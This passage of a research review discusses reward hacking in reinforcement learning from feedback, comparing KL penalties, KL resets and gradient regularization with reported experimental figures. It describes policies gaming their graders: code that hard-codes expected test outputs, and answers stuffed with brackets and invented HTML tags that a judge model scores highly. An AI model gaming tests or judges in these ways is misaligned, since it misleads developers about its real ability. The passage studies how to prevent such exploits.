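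Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the training objective. This pushes training towards flat regions, where small changes to the network's parameters hardly change the reward. They argue that similar responses should receive similar scores in a flat region. If true quality also changes smoothly, then when two similar responses receive very different scores, at least one score is wrong. For example, if two responses differ by at most 1 in true reward but by 5 in score, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 99% of the time, when the true figure is at most 73%.

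The proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and a language model has neither, so Ackermann and colleagues also measured the relationship directly. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, the gradient's length rose and fell with the reward model's error on the policy's own responses.

On a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the responses of a three-billion-parameter policy to reference answers 26% of the time before reinforcement learning, 44% after training with no safeguard, 53% with a KL penalty, and 59% with gradient regularization and no KL penalty. The order was the same at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the differences were smaller.

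This suggests that a KL budget doesn't fully determine what training finds. The gradient method doesn't limit the distance from the base policy, yet it prevented more damage than a KL penalty tuned for each model size. If the researchers are right about the reason, many of the exploits that training found were narrow peaks, and a policy could move far from the base policy without ending up on one.

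In a related experiment, the KL penalty was reset periodically by making the current policy the one from which it measures divergence. In theory, with a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy after i resets is the one that an unreset penalty of weight β/i would give, so each reset allows the policy to move further. But on the summarization task, no weight for an ordinary penalty matched the result with resets, so the path of training mattered as well as the size of the penalty. With the same one-billion-parameter model, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference from 62% to 78%.

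Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if a reward model overrates a broad, flat region of responses, since the gradient would then be falsely reassuring. The stock openers that judges accept on most questions may be an exploit of this kind.

### Tests and judges as graders

Besides language model judges, developers use programs as graders, such as tests run on a model's code. Unlike reward models, these graders are not networks trained on human preferences. Their errors are flaws in the tests, and their rewards have a fixed maximum, so they cannot cause catastrophic Goodhart. But they show what training finds when exploits are easy to sample.

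As with the stock openers, the optimal policy under a reward of 0 or 1 keeps the base policy's ratio of exploits to correct answers, which depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose a coding model passes the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs in one attempt in 1,000. If it solves the task honestly half the time, exploits make up about 0.2% of the attempts that pass. If it solves the task honestly once in 10,000 attempts, they make up 91%, so training would mostly reinforce exploits. Always passing this harder task requires only 6.8 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. Training can therefore reinforce exploits without a heavy tail or an adversarial search.

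According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work on training with rule-based rewards often omits the KL penalty because it slows learning. Without the penalty, only sampling limits what a policy can reach.

One experiment tested how much the quality of the grader matters by training Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, with two graders. One was a rule that checked the answer. The other was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test questions, with the size of the trained model in billions of parameters.

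| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty was slightly harmful or made no difference. With the judge, it prevented a collapse at 1.5 billion parameters and produced a useful model. Without the penalty, the policy learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. Ackermann and colleagues' plots of the smaller model's run show the judge's score rising sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the gradient norm growing as the policy learned the exploit.

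The 1.9% comes from a single run, while the figures for the smaller model are averages over three runs. Rules of this kind usually accept an answer only in a set format, so some of the collapse may come from formatting errors rather than worse arithmetic. Even so, the brackets and tags are the closest thing to gibberish that any of these policies produced from a normal starting point, and the KL penalty prevented the worst of the damage.

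A rule can also distort training without making any mistakes. On harder mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without gradient regularization kept improving on the easiest fifth of the questions after 250 steps, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call the unregularized model's pattern reward hacking, which stretches the term because the rule graded every answer accurately.

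### From readable text to gibberish

Many small updates can take a policy far from where it started. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the policy produced by the last. If a policy moves 250 nats in 1,000 equal steps, and KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, each policy differs from the one before it by only about 0.00025 nats.

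As with the earlier exploit built from four unusual choices, this works only if the reward rises along the way. Training could reach the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues gradually, since a summary can become a little longer, more urgent or more abrupt and stay readable. Gibberish is harder to reach. In the attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, the scrambled responses scored far below random strings before training, so a policy that began to replace fluent sentences with similar nonsense would probably lose reward at first, and reinforcement learning would push it back toward fluent text long before it reached the high-scoring patterns.

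Training may be able to reach some of these inputs gradually from ordinary text. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model gave high scores to long responses with nonsense in the middle. A response with one nonsensical sentence is close to ordinary text, so if each added sentence of nonsense raised the score, training could lengthen the nonsense step by step. Bukharin and colleagues found this weakness by starting from a normal chat model, without substituting tokens, but they used a second reward model to push the search towards bad text.

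Of the policies trained with a KL penalty, the 250-nat summarizer came closest to gibberish, but its output still described the post. The penalized attack by Zhang and colleagues fed a reward model nonsense, but only because the two models used different vocabularies. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the policy learned to say nothing while staying within a strict KL budget. These examples suggest that a KL penalty steers training towards simple or readable exploits. This is expected, since such exploits should require fewer nats of KL divergence.

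Most of these runs were also short. The prolonged training by Bukharin and colleagues lasted 150 steps with the gold model and 240 with human preference data. Runs this short can show which exploits come first, but a policy might need far longer to reach high-scoring gibberish if it had to pass through many intermediate stages.
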